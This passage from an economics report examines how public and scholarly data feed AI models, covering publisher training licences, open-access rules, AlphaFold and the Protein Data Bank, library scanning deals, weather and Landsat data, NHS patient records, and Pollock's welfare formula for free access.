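Cambridge has explained its terms in the most detail. Ben Denne, who runs Cambridge's academic books programme, said in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that its old contracts probably already allowed AI licensing because they covered derivative uses. Cambridge asked for consent anyway, since nobody had this technology in mind when signing. By January 2025 it had contacted about 17,000 authors, and most had agreed. For books with many contributors, Cambridge asks only the editors, and the contributors typically receive no royalties.

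Even a generous royalty rate produces small payments. If a developer paid $5 million for 20,000 books, each book would be credited with $250, and its author would get $50. HarperCollins authors get $2,500 a title under the deal described earlier. For a search tool that retrieves passages, Cambridge would instead divide the money by each book's use, if the developer can measure it, so a popular textbook could earn far more than an obscure monograph.

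Denne expected most training licences to last two to five years. The developer would then destroy its copy of the books but keep the models it had already trained, and would have to renew the licence to train new ones. A contract can therefore bring in repeated payments, although the publisher would find it hard to check that the developer had deleted the files.

Academics also care about credit, which helps them get jobs and promotions. Denne called attribution a "red line" and said Cambridge had been prepared to walk away from companies that thought it impossible. A promise of attribution is worth much less in a training licence than in a retrieval licence, because a trained model generally can't identify its sources.

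### What open-access rules change

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more on medical research than any other public funder. Its old rules let publishers keep a funded article behind a paywall for up to a year. For articles accepted on or after 1 July 2025, authors must send the final manuscript to PubMed Central, which releases it on the day of publication.

The new policy makes the manuscript free to read but does not require an open licence. The author or publisher still holds the copyright, so a developer needs permission to train on the manuscript unless the training qualifies as fair use. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, goes further and generally requires a Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) licence, an open licence whose main condition is that re-users credit the authors.

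| Status of the article | Who can charge for permission to train on it | What a developer can get for free |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a paywall, copyright transferred | The publisher | Usually only the abstract |
| Free in PubMed Central, no open licence | The copyright holder, unless training is fair use | The manuscript, to read |
| Open licence that bars commercial use and adaptation (CC BY-NC-ND) | The copyright holder, unless training is fair use | The article, to read and share non-commercially |
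| CC BY | Nobody | The article, for any use with attribution |

The end of the one-year delay probably does little harm to sales of training data if buyers mostly take older titles. It matters more for the subscriptions Wiley is now selling. A drug company that wants new findings can read the NIH-funded ones on the day they appear, so a subscription has to offer something else, such as better formatting, wider coverage or the right to process the text by computer.

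Publishers can respond by choosing a stricter licence. Cambridge leaves CC BY books out of its AI deals, because anyone may already re-use them. Denne said Cambridge was considering CC BY-NC-ND as its default for open-access books, and that it would treat AI training as an adaptation needing separate permission. The books would still be free to read, but Cambridge could sell them to developers.

Suppose a publisher could charge a developer $2 million for 100,000 publicly funded articles. If all of them are CC BY, the developer can download them for free and keep the $2 million, though competition may later force it to pass the saving on to users, as in the market example above. The researchers and the funding agency lose nothing, because neither would have received any of the fee.

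An open licence therefore moves money from the publisher to the developer and perhaps its customers. It also gives access to people who would never have paid $2 million, including university laboratories, hospitals and small companies, and this is the best reason for a public funder to insist on it. However, the public gives up a bargaining position. If the agency or the university kept the right to license commercial AI use, it could collect the fee itself, but it would then face the same pricing and negotiation problems that publishers face now.

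Publishers can still earn money from open access. Many journals charge authors a fee to publish an open article, and the research grant often covers it. Taxpayers can therefore pay for the research and again for its publication, and an AI developer can then use the article for free. Wiley names these fees and AI licensing as reasons for its research division's growth.

Two legal questions could change this. Denne suggested that even a CC BY licence may not cover some AI uses, because they give no credit. But if American courts decide that training a chatbot is fair use, developers will not need a licence for any article they have obtained lawfully, and publishers will be able to sell them only clean files and quick delivery.

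### How AlphaFold used the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on how the chain folds. Working out the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank. Journals and funders made deposit a condition of publication or support, and anyone can download the whole archive for free.

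The archive's American operator has estimated that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, the roughly 170,000 structures available to Google's DeepMind would cost $17 billion to replace. Public agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan pay to run the archive and also paid for much of the laboratory work.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The system first searches public databases for similar sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The system also searches the Protein Data Bank for known structures that resemble the target and can use up to four as templates. A neural network combines this evidence and outputs a position in space for each atom.

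During training, a program compared these positions with the ones scientists had measured and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the distance between them. DeepMind then used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures. Three quarters of the final network's training examples were these predictions, and the rest came from the archive. This use of synthetic data was successful, but it depended on real data because the network that made the predictions had learned from the archive.

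The training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which would have cost about $34,000 at Google's public rental prices. Salaries and years of failed experiments must have cost far more, but DeepMind's total spending is unlikely to have come near $17 billion. In that year's international test of prediction methods, the model's typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best method's was nearly three times as large.

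### What came back and what stayed private

The public got a great deal back from AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the code in July 2021. It first limited the trained parameters to non-commercial use, then opened them to everyone in January 2022. DeepMind and the publicly funded European Bioinformatics Institute also released a free database of predicted protein structures, which grew to more than 200 million. By the time two DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, over two million people had used AlphaFold 2. A laboratory that once spent a year on a structure could often start from a good prediction.

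DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. It announced the system in May 2024 without the code, and scientists could use it only through a website with a daily limit. After more than a thousand of them protested, DeepMind released the code that November. Academics can apply for the parameters, but the terms forbid commercial use.

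Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, uses this line of research to design drugs. In January 2024 it signed contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay up to $2.9 billion more if the projects succeed. In February 2026 Isomorphic described a more advanced prediction system but kept its code and parameters private. The contracts give the Protein Data Bank no share. However, the money also pays for chemists, computing power and later research, and Isomorphic may never receive most of the $2.9 billion.

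Free data has limited how much of the gain DeepMind can keep. A group at the University of Washington published a rival to AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, in November 2024. Both groups trained on the Protein Data Bank. Boltz-1's license allows commercial use, so drug companies can now use a model of this kind without paying Isomorphic.

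The next advantage may come from private data. Drug companies hold thousands of structures of proteins bound to experimental drugs that they have never deposited in a public archive. Several have begun training a shared model on these structures without showing them to one another. The companies can charge developers for the structures or keep them for themselves.

### If the archive had charged for access

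The effect of charging for access to the archive would have depended on the price. Its American part cost about $7 million a year to run in the late 2010s. Google could easily have paid that alone, and AlphaFold 2 would probably have appeared at about the same time. A price meant to recover the $17 billion would have stopped the project, since nobody knew in 2018 whether it would work.

Even an affordable fee would have changed who took part. If a licence had cost $100,000 a year, Google would have paid, but many university groups would not. That would have left fewer competitors to test ideas and later to rebuild AlphaFold 3. DeepMind would also have had less reason to release its own code, although it might have done so anyway for scientific prestige. Scientists might also have resisted giving their structures to an archive that sold them.

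Research on the human genome supports this concern. The American company Celera sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and for up to two years it required other companies to negotiate a licence to use them commercially. In 2013, the economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with others and found that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the genes became free to use. Charging for protein structures could have done similar damage, though the percentage may differ because proteins and genes are different.

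An archive can charge for access and survive. The Cambridge Structural Database, which holds the structures of small molecules, has relied heavily on subscriptions from universities and companies for decades. It lets anyone view single structures for free and charges for the full collection and its software. The Protein Data Bank could have copied this model or charged only companies, and academic groups would still have had access.

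It would have been better still for the public if the archive had asked commercial users for a small share of any drug revenue instead of a fee in advance. Companies could then have started uncertain projects without paying for access. But someone would have had to prove, perhaps fifteen years later, that a particular drug came from the archive, and companies would have had a reason to avoid using the archive. For a resource that cost $7 million a year to run, legal costs might have used up much of the income until a major drug succeeded.

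### Library books and AI companies

A library book from 1850 has no copyright owner to pay, but a developer can't train on it until someone has scanned the pages and turned the images into text. Whoever pays for that work can ask for control of the files.

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006 as part of Google Books and paid most of the scanning cost. Google and Harvard both kept copies. In June 2025, a group at Harvard's law library released the text of 983,004 of these volumes, all of which it had identified as out of copyright. Microsoft and OpenAI funded the group, and Google helped retrieve the scans and clear them for release. The collection contains 242 billion tokens, equivalent to between 0.7% and 1.7% of a recent large training corpus.

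Anyone could apply to download the files, not just the companies that funded the release, although the first terms restricted commercial use. Google had held its own scans for nearly two decades, so the developers with the most to gain were its competitors, including the two funders. Their money supported a shared resource that also reduced Google's private advantage. Harvard is a private university and taxpayers did not buy most of these books, which are public only in the sense that no one holds copyright in the text.

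In March 2025 OpenAI announced $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models for 15 research institutions, including Oxford. Oxford's Bodleian Library is scanning rare texts, starting with about 3,500 early dissertations, and using OpenAI's models to transcribe them. OpenAI gave only the programme's total, so the Bodleian's share is unclear.

OpenAI said the project would let scholars worldwide search the texts, which suggests that it did not buy exclusive use of them. The library gains transcripts it might not have been able to afford. By default, OpenAI does not train on material customers send through its API, so to train on the texts it would need Oxford's agreement or would have to wait for their publication. OpenAI may gain more from learning how well its models handle old handwriting and Latin type, and from being associated with a famous library. The contract could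 settle these questions, and a public university that lends its collections to a company has good reason to publish the contract.

### Europe's limit on exclusive digitisation

The EU's Open Data Directive generally bans exclusive deals over public documents but makes an exception for digitising cultural collections. Exclusivity should "in general" last no more than ten years. A longer agreement is legal if the parties review it in the eleventh year and every seven years after that. The library must receive a free copy of the scans, which others can re-use once the exclusive period ends.

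Critics say the limit is too weak. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026), an article from a Greek organisation that promotes open technology, reports that parties often extend these agreements without further checks. COMMUNIA wants the Digital Omnibus to forbid renewals after ten years. It welcomed the draft report of the European Parliament's lead committees as a strong step on exclusivity. Members then proposed amendments on exclusivity over the summer.

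The argument for some exclusivity is that a company will not pay for scanning if its rivals can copy the files the next day. Suppose a firm spends €3 million on scanning 100,000 books and earns €500,000 a year from them. At an interest rate of 5%, it recovers its money in a little over seven years, so a ten-year exclusive right leaves it with a reasonable profit. Renewing the right for seven more years would bring in another €3.5 million, nearly all of it rent, for work the firm had already finished.

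A fixed limit can also be too short. If the same books earned only €300,000 a year, the firm would need about 14 years to recover its costs and would refuse a ten-year deal. The library would then have to find public money or leave the books unscanned. The present rule allows for such cases, but the library that reviews them may depend on the same company for its website and storage. A stricter rule could permit renewal only if the company opened its accounts and showed that it had not yet recovered its costs.

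A developer with sole use of a national library's scans for ten years, until 2036, could train many generations of models on them before its competitors could use them. For a small language with few other digital texts, that developer could become the only company with a model that handles the language well. A library could avoid this by letting other developers join the agreement at any time if they paid a fair share of the scanning bill. The first company would get part of its money back, and its rivals could use the books years earlier.

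## Weather, satellite and health data

Governments give away weather records and satellite images but usually release patient records only under contract. AI companies have used the weather records to build forecasting models, one of which now helps the US National Hurricane Center predict where storms will go. Satellite images helped small companies find gold, although established companies made most of the extra discoveries. British hospitals have accepted free software, shares and royalties in return for patient data, but some of those benefits did not last.

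The models in this section mostly do one job, such as forecasting storms or reading eye scans, and are not frontier models. They are useful for comparison because it is easier to see what the public data contributed and what the public got back.

### How weather observations become training data

Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, but an AI forecasting model needs a complete record to learn from. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, produces one with EU funding. This reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, is called ERA5 and gives temperature, wind, humidity and many other quantities for every hour since 1940, on a grid of points about 31 kilometres apart.

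ECMWF fills the gaps by combining the observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. The more reliable of the two gets more weight. For a single temperature, the calculation is

best estimate = (F/*f*² + O/*o*²) ÷ (1/*f*² + 1/*o*²)

where F is the forecast, O the observation, and *f* and *o* their typical errors. If the forecast is 14°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer shows 16°C with a typical error of 0.5°C, the thermometer gets four times the weight and the best estimate is 15.6°C. ERA5 makes this kind of adjustment for millions of values together. The laws of physics connect them, so a pressure reading at one place also improves the estimate of the wind nearby.

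DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on 39 years of ERA5 data. The model takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Training reduced the squared difference between its predictions and ERA5. To forecast ten days ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, which would have cost roughly $70,000 to rent at public prices. Salaries and failed experiments cost extra, but computing power was not a major barrier. Huawei, NVIDIA and Microsoft have also trained weather models on ERA5, and ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. This is close to the open entry described earlier.

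A 31-kilometre grid is too coarse to show the small, violent core of a hurricane clearly. DeepMind therefore also trained its cyclone model on a database of the paths, strength and size of nearly 5,000 past storms. Public forecasting agencies had compiled those records over decades.

### What hurricane forecasters get back

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

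The model also did well over the season, so its success with one storm is less likely to have been luck. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to early September it had predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the center's official path forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, but only matched them on storm strength. The center's forecasters can see the model's output before they issue a forecast, so the official forecasts are probably better than they would be without it.

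The improvement in cyclone forecasts can give people an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). A county can use that day to evacuate a hospital or to avoid evacuating a town that the storm will miss. People on the coast benefit whether or not they use Google products, and their gain does not appear in Google's revenue.

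DeepMind deserves some of the credit. Its competitors can also download ERA5, yet *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how differently other AI models perform on hurricanes. Access to the public archive was necessary but not sufficient to produce the best model.

Weather agencies have a bargaining position that courts lack. An AI weather model needs current conditions as its starting point, and public agencies estimate these several times a day from new observations. A company with a full copy of ERA5's record of past weather couldn't forecast next week's hurricane without this current data. The agencies seldom use their position to charge for data, partly because they depend on one another. The World Meteorological Organization's 2021 data policy requires members to exchange core observations for free, and a country that began selling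 its own could put that exchange at risk.

### Which forecasts are free

Anyone can download ERA5 for free and use it commercially. ECMWF used to sell much of its current forecast data. In October 2025 it put the whole catalogue under an open licence, but it still charges customers who want the most detailed data delivered quickly. An energy trader who needs a forecast within minutes therefore helps pay for the delivery service, but a student who can wait does not have to pay.

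Google also gives some of its work away. It shows cyclone forecasts on a free website, Weather Lab, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it was open-sourcing the cyclone model. Google offers forecasts to businesses through its cloud services, where customers pay for storage and computing. It may earn more from those services, and from a better reputation, than it would from selling hurricane forecasts to governments.

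Google has no obligation to release its next weather model. By September, Weather Lab was already showing results from a newer experimental system, WeatherNext 3. DeepMind opened AlphaFold 2 to everyone and then restricted AlphaFold 3, and it could do the same with its weather models. The risk to the public is smaller here because a public agency can afford to train a replacement, as ECMWF has shown, though it would need to keep enough skilled staff.

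### How Landsat images became free

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. NASA develops the satellites, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps the archive. For most of the programme's history, users paid for each image, or scene, and the price depended heavily on who ran the system.

| Year | Price of a scene | Scenes supplied |
|---|---|---|
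| 1972 | $10 to $50 for a photographic copy | – |
| 1979 | $200 for a digital image | – |
| 1995 | $4,000 | – |
| 2001 | About $600 | 25,000 in the financial year |
| 2009 | Free | More than 1 million in the financial year |

The price peaked when a private company, EOSAT, operated the satellites and had to recover its costs. USGS quotes a professor whose graduate students spent years working on a single image because they could not afford more. In January 2008, officials at USGS and NASA signed a policy that made every image free. The number of images distributed from the archive rose from 53 a day to 5,775.

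The government gave up little revenue. Even in 2001, the best year before the price change, 25,000 scenes at $600 each would have brought in only $15 million. By 2023 users had downloaded more than 160 million scenes, according to USGS (2023). Cheaper storage and faster internet would have increased use anyway, but the jump came so soon after the price change that the policy must explain much of it.

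Downloads can rise a hundredfold without benefits rising as much. People who paid $600 for a scene expected it to be worth at least that much, while someone who downloads a free one may look at it once and delete it.

USGS's *Landsat’s Economic Value increases to $25.6 Billion in 2023* divides the total volume of data that people accessed by the size of an average scene, which gives 65.6 million scenes. It then multiplies that number by $390, a value per scene based on user surveys, past costs and commercial prices. But a program that reads the same scene three times in the cloud may count three times, and few users would pay $390 each time. At $10 a scene, the total would be $656 million.

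Savings in particular programmes are easier to believe. According to USGS, Landsat helps the US government prevent crop insurance fraud worth $100 million a year. That is several times what the archive could have earned from sales in 2001. The government might have bought images for this purpose even at the old price, so the whole saving can't be attributed to free access. Still, the example shows that a government can profit from its own data without charging companies for it.

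### A natural experiment in gold exploration

In *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj (2022) measured how Landsat satellite images affected companies looking for gold. Gold often lies along faults in the Earth's crust. Each image covers a square 185 kilometres wide, so it can reveal a long fault that a prospector on the ground would miss.

The satellite coverage had gaps because NASA put the United States first, tape recorders on the satellites wore out, and clouds hid the ground. These causes had nothing to do with gold, so companies in two equally promising regions could get their first usable image years apart. Comparing photographed regions with the rest therefore avoids the bias that would arise if NASA had started with the regions most likely to contain gold.

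Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, an earlier draft of the study, divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks and matched them with 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. The main equation was

Y(*i*,*t*) = α + β × Mapped(*i*,*t*) + γ(*i*) + δ(*t*) + ε(*i*,*t*)

Y is 1 if a company reported a discovery in block *i* in year *t*, and 0 otherwise. Mapped becomes 1 once the block has an image or, in a second version, an image with less than 30% cloud. β is the change in the chance of a discovery after a block gets its image, compared with blocks that don't have one yet. γ accounts for lasting differences between blocks, such as richer rock, and δ for changes that affect every block in a given year, such as a higher gold price. α is a constant, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

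In the draft, β was about 0.16 percentage points a year. The average chance of a discovery was 0.19%, so an image nearly doubled the chance, and the effect in the published study was similar. Discoveries in the two groups of blocks followed similar trends before the images arrived and diverged about seven years afterwards, which is roughly how long exploration takes.

A second method used each block's usual cloudiness to predict when a clear image would arrive, and it produced a much larger estimate. Nagaraj acknowledges that cloudiness may be unsuitable for this purpose, for instance if clouds also made it harder to work in a region. The near doubling is therefore the safer estimate.

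### How small explorers gained

Small companies, which the industry calls juniors, made about 10% of discoveries before Landsat and about 25% afterward in regions with images. The chance that a junior would find gold in a given block rose nearly sixfold, while an established company's chance rose by a factor of 1.7. Established companies still made about three quarters of the extra discoveries because their chance was much higher to begin with.

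A satellite image can matter more to a newcomer than to an established company. In a hypothetical example, a site has a 10% chance of containing gold worth $100 million, so exploring it is worth $10 million on average. An established company with its own aerial surveys can explore the site for $5 million and goes ahead, while a newcomer would have to spend $20 million and stays away. If a satellite image reveals a fault that raises the chance of gold to 28%, exploration is worth $28 million on average, and both companies have a reason to try.

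Small companies gained most from satellite images in regions with secure property rights and clear regulations. In regions with the weakest institutions they gained nothing, while established companies still benefited. Nagaraj based this comparison on a 2014 survey of mining managers, conducted decades after the discoveries, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The study counts discoveries but does not track who received the profits. Some of the money would have gone to landowners, or to governments as taxes and royalties. Users of gold probably gained little, since a few extra mines hardly affect the world price.

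### Does the gold result apply to AI training?

The result applies best where an entrant can afford everything else it needs. Nagaraj puts early prospecting at about $2 million a year per project, which a small company could raise from investors. No such company could pay a frontier developer's computing bill of billions of dollars a quarter, even with free public text.

Small companies can compete in kinds of AI that cost less to build. A weather model needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and a start-up can adapt an open-weight language model to answer questions about planning law instead of training one from scratch. In those markets, public data could plausibly raise the share of newcomers, as Landsat did, though the gold study gives no reason to expect newcomers to take most of the gain.

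Many companies can use the same satellite image to look for gold, but once one of them secures the right to mine a deposit, its rivals can't mine it. Developers that train on the same court judgments can all sell legal answers, so customers should get more of the benefit from public text than they did from the gold maps, unless scarce computing power keeps competitors out.

The study also does not show that data must be free. Companies paid $10 to $50 for the early images, which is little compared with the cost of a drilling project. Nagaraj compared places that had images with places that did not, so the result provides little evidence about whether a small fee would have discouraged anyone. The fall in price from $600 to nothing in 2008 is better evidence, at least for universities.

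### Landsat's move to private suppliers

NASA and USGS now plan to buy more images from companies. According to NASA, they aim to use commercial data in all or most Landsat products by 2035. In October 2026, NASA awarded the satellite company EarthDaily a $3 million order to test its images against Landsat's standards (Faleti, 2026, *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration*). The government still plans to launch another satellite of its own, USGS's Landsat 10, in 2031.

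Who benefits will depend on the licence. If the government buys the right to publish the images for everyone, the supplier will charge more because it can no longer sell them to farmers, insurers and AI companies. A licence that covers only government use would be cheaper, but other users would have to pay the supplier, much as they did in the 1990s. The plan includes a commitment to open science, which points towards the more expensive licence.

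### Why hospitals share patient records under contract

Patients give doctors private information because they expect it to be kept confidential. Removing names from health records does not fully protect patients. Someone who knows when a neighbour broke a leg and when she had a baby might identify her record from those two dates and read the rest of it. British law therefore limits who may use health records and for what purpose, and patients in England can opt out of some uses in research and planning.

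A hospital can use a contract to restrict what a company does with the data, forbid attempts to identify patients and require the company to delete its copy. The NHS increasingly avoids handing over a copy. Instead, approved researchers log in to a protected system, which the NHS calls a secure data environment, and analyse records without names. They can take out only results that staff have checked.

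This arrangement also gives the NHS the same bargaining power that a supplier of retrieval has, because companies need continuing access. But AI makes the checking harder. Staff can tell whether a table of averages reveals anything about an individual much more easily than they can tell whether a trained model has memorised parts of some records.

### What hospitals received from DeepMind

The kidney app described earlier, called Streams, came from DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The trust supplied the records of many patients who had no kidney disease. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records.

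Streams applied a standard NHS formula to test results and did not learn from those patient records, so the trust received software but did not help train a model. Google took over Streams when it absorbed DeepMind's health team, and in 2021 it announced that it would shut the app down. The hospital had a useful tool for a few years but no lasting share in what came of the arrangement.

In 2016, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London gave DeepMind about a million eye scans, without patients' names, to train a model that detects disease. In return, Moorfields would get free use of any approved product that resulted from the research, at its 30 sites for five years. In a test published in 2018, the model recommended the right referral about 94% of the time, matching leading specialists.

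That promise depended on a product reaching the market, but Moorfields could immediately use the database that DeepMind had helped to clean and label. It kept the database, and its researchers used it for other studies. A hospital that keeps control of its data can share it with a company and still build its own models. In 2023 Moorfields and University College London released RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million eye images that other researchers can use for non-commercial work.

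### Shares, royalties and early access

Some hospitals have taken a stake in the company that uses their data. Sensyne Health, a British company that listed on the stock market in 2018, gave shares and promised royalties to NHS trusts, including Oxford University Hospitals, in return for access to anonymised records. By early 2022 Sensyne was running out of cash and its shares had lost nearly all their value, so the trusts would have done better with a modest upfront payment.

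The choice between these terms depends mainly on who should bear the risk. A start-up's product might have a one-in-five chance of earning £50 million in sales and otherwise earn nothing. A 2% royalty would bring the hospital £1 million if the product succeeds, or £200,000 on average. An upfront fee of £200,000 is worth the same on average and is much safer for the hospital, but the start-up may not have the money.

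Discounts are harder to value than cash. Free use of a product is worth nothing to a hospital that would never have bought it, and it can leave the hospital dependent on one supplier when the free period ends. One advantage over cash is that the hospital's patients are likely to see some of the benefit.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data and samples from half a million volunteers. Four drug companies contributed £100 million towards sequencing the volunteers' genomes and had exclusive access to the results for nine months. Other approved researchers could then use the results, which made the resource more valuable for them too.

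### Medical models trained on NHS records

The best-known recent attempt to train a model on NHS records is Foresight, developed by researchers at University College London and King's College London. They turned each patient's record into a timeline of diagnoses, treatments and hospital visits. The model learned to predict the next event, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. A version announced in 2025 was trained inside the NHS's secure data environment on data about roughly 57 million people in England, with names removed.

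Foresight is a narrow medical model, although the researchers built that version from Meta's general-purpose Llama 2. They brought Llama 2 into the NHS and did not send patient records to Meta. Frontier models learn much of their medicine from research papers and public websites, and British patient records are not known to influence how ChatGPT or Claude answers medical questions.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that nobody had consulted them about using family doctors' records. medConfidential, which campaigns for patient confidentiality, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project claimed success without any evidence of it in its own preprint. If medConfidential is right, patients took on a privacy risk for a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated.

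### What companies may pay the Health Data Research Service

Under the UK government's 2019 principles for these agreements, NHS bodies should seek fair terms and not give anyone exclusive use of raw data, but the principles do not set a price. In *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, Olajide, Leo and colleagues (October 2026) produced guidance for hospital trusts in northern England on working out what a commercial request costs them. They write that no published guidance had covered the full range of these costs, so trusts risked charging too little or undercutting one another.

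Recovering costs is a sensible minimum, but it does not give the NHS a share of any profit. Whether taxpayers should receive more depends on how much the records add to the product and whether the company could get similar records elsewhere.

The new Health Data Research Service (HDRS) could strengthen the NHS's bargaining position by giving researchers a single route to data from many organisations. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, promised up to £600 million for it in 2025. So far the service's role has been to fund researchers. In December 2026, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects that use NHS data.

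It is unclear what companies will pay HDRS, or whether the NHS will receive revenue shares, equity or discounts on resulting products. medConfidential notes that the service has funding for only five years, which could pressure it to earn money from companies. A single national seller can ask for more than competing hospitals, especially for rare diseases where few other countries have enough patients. For common conditions, a drug company that dislikes the price can buy American records instead.

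## Charging companies for public data

Free access usually creates more total value than charging every user, because a fee turns away people who would cost almost nothing to supply. Charging only very large companies could avoid most of that loss, and the European Union is considering such a fee. The main difficulty is that a company can often get openly licensed data from someone who has already downloaded it. Public bodies would then have to charge for fast, complete and reliable delivery, which would bring in much less than charging for the data itself.

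### Pollock's case for free access

In 2008 the economist Rufus Pollock compared cost recovery with marginal-cost pricing, which for data means a price close to zero. Pollock had earlier founded the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data. In his model, he values free access by the amount of additional use that fees would prevent.

Suppose a dataset costs £1 million a year to produce and 100 companies pay £10,000 each for it. The agency then makes it free, and the number of users doubles to 200. The data is worth something to the 100 new users, but less than £10,000. If their valuations are spread evenly between zero and £10,000, the average is £5,000 and together they gain £500,000. Economists call this gain, which the fee had prevented, the deadweight loss of the fee.

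To generalise, let P be the price under cost recovery, Q the number of users at that price and F the fixed cost of producing the data, so that PQ = F. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which use grows for each percentage point cut from the price. When the price falls by 100%, use grows by εQ, and the area of the triangle is

½ × P × εQ = ½εF

Pollock then made two adjustments. He multiplied the area by λ, a spillover factor, because companies build products from public data and their customers benefit too. If there are no such benefits, λ is 1. He also counted each pound of benefit to users as worth 80p of public money, since the government could have spent that money on something else. Multiplying ½ by 0.8 gives 2/5, so the gain in welfare from free access is

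ΔW = (2/5) · F · λ · ε

With λ and ε both equal to 1, the £1 million dataset yields a gain of £400,000.

This short version omits a cost. The original 100 companies save £1 million in fees, which taxpayers now have to find. If a pound in the companies' hands counts for only 80p, the transfer loses £200,000. The full formula subtracts it:

ΔW = F [ ½θλε − (1 − θ)(1 − *g*) ]

Here θ is the weight of 0.8, and *g* is the share of users that are public bodies, whose fees came out of taxes anyway. If none of the 100 users is a public body, the gain in the example falls from £400,000 to £200,000. Pollock left the subtraction out of later work, arguing that it is small compared with the other terms. That is reasonable when λ and ε are large, but in this example the subtraction halves the gain.

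### The British estimate

According to the UK Government's *Value of Public Sector Data Estimate* (2025), public bodies invest about £30 billion a year in data, and all the data they record has a potential value to the economy of £15 billion to £200 billion.

Officials reached the £30 billion by multiplying the time that public employees spend on data tasks by their pay, and adding the cost of some contracts with outside firms. For the civil service, the tasks include entering data, updating case files and processing forms. For hospitals, schools, police forces and councils, they also include taking notes, booking appointments and writing up medical records. The estimate excludes software and servers, so it understates what the data costs.

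The lower end of the range, £15 billion, assumes no spillovers and an elasticity of 1. With those values, the short formula gives 2/5 × £30 billion, or £12 billion. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because F would have to be £37.5 billion to produce £15 billion. The government does not explain it. Officials most likely left out the weight of 0.8, since half of £30 billion is exactly £15 billion. The subtracted term cannot explain the gap, because including it only lowers the result. With θ at 0.8 and no public bodies among the users, the full formula gives £6 billion.

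At the other end, a value of £200 billion requires λ × ε to be about 13 without the 0.8 weight, or about 17 with it. A spillover factor of 5 and an elasticity of 3 would come close. An elasticity of 3 means that four times as many people would use the data if it were free, which is plausible for some datasets but perhaps not for the average police or hospital record. The UK Government describes both parameters as highly uncertain.

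The triangle can overstate the value of extra use when elasticity is high, as with the Landsat archive. Once the satellite images were free, users downloaded about 975,000 more of them a year. A straight demand line implies that these were worth an average of $300 each, half the old price of $600, for a total of about $290 million a year. But many people who download a free image would have paid only a dollar or two for it, so the true demand curve probably lies well below the straight line.

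### What the estimate leaves out

The range includes value that people already get, for example from travel apps that use transport data and from English winemakers' use of the Environment Agency's laser surveys of the landscape. It also includes value that nobody can get, because releasing the records would endanger privacy or national security. The range is therefore not a forecast of what opening more data would add to the economy, and the UK Government does not estimate how much would remain after subtracting these two parts.

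The estimate is too low in one respect. The formula assumes that anyone can buy the data at cost, but many public records are not available at any price, and the triangle does not include the value that opening them would create.

More importantly for the question of who gains, the formula treats the money existing users save as a transfer that more or less cancels out. In the example, the 100 companies keep £1 million that they used to pay in fees, and the formula counts only the 20p in the pound lost in the transfer. Critics of free access object to this transfer. The £15 billion excludes the saving to a frontier developer that would otherwise have paid for court judgments or planning records.

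The weight θ is the one place where Pollock's model touches on distribution. He based 0.8 on estimates of how income is spread among the population. If most of the benefit went to wealthy shareholders, a lower weight would be reasonable. With no public bodies among the users, free access beats cost recovery only if

θ > 2 ÷ (2 + λε)

In the cautious case, where λε = 1, free access raises welfare only if the weight is above two thirds. At a weight of 0.6, free access to the whole £30 billion of data would lower welfare by £3 billion. If λε is 15, any weight above 0.12 is enough. The case for free access therefore holds for nearly any view of fairness if public data has large spillovers, but otherwise depends heavily on who the users are.

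### Arguments for charging

Free public data needs funding every year. The UK Government acknowledges that a public body short of funds may struggle to justify free access even when the benefits outweigh the costs, because it has other priorities to fund. Such a body may update its records less often or put off repairing its website. Ordnance Survey, the government-owned British mapping company, avoids some of this pressure by selling data.

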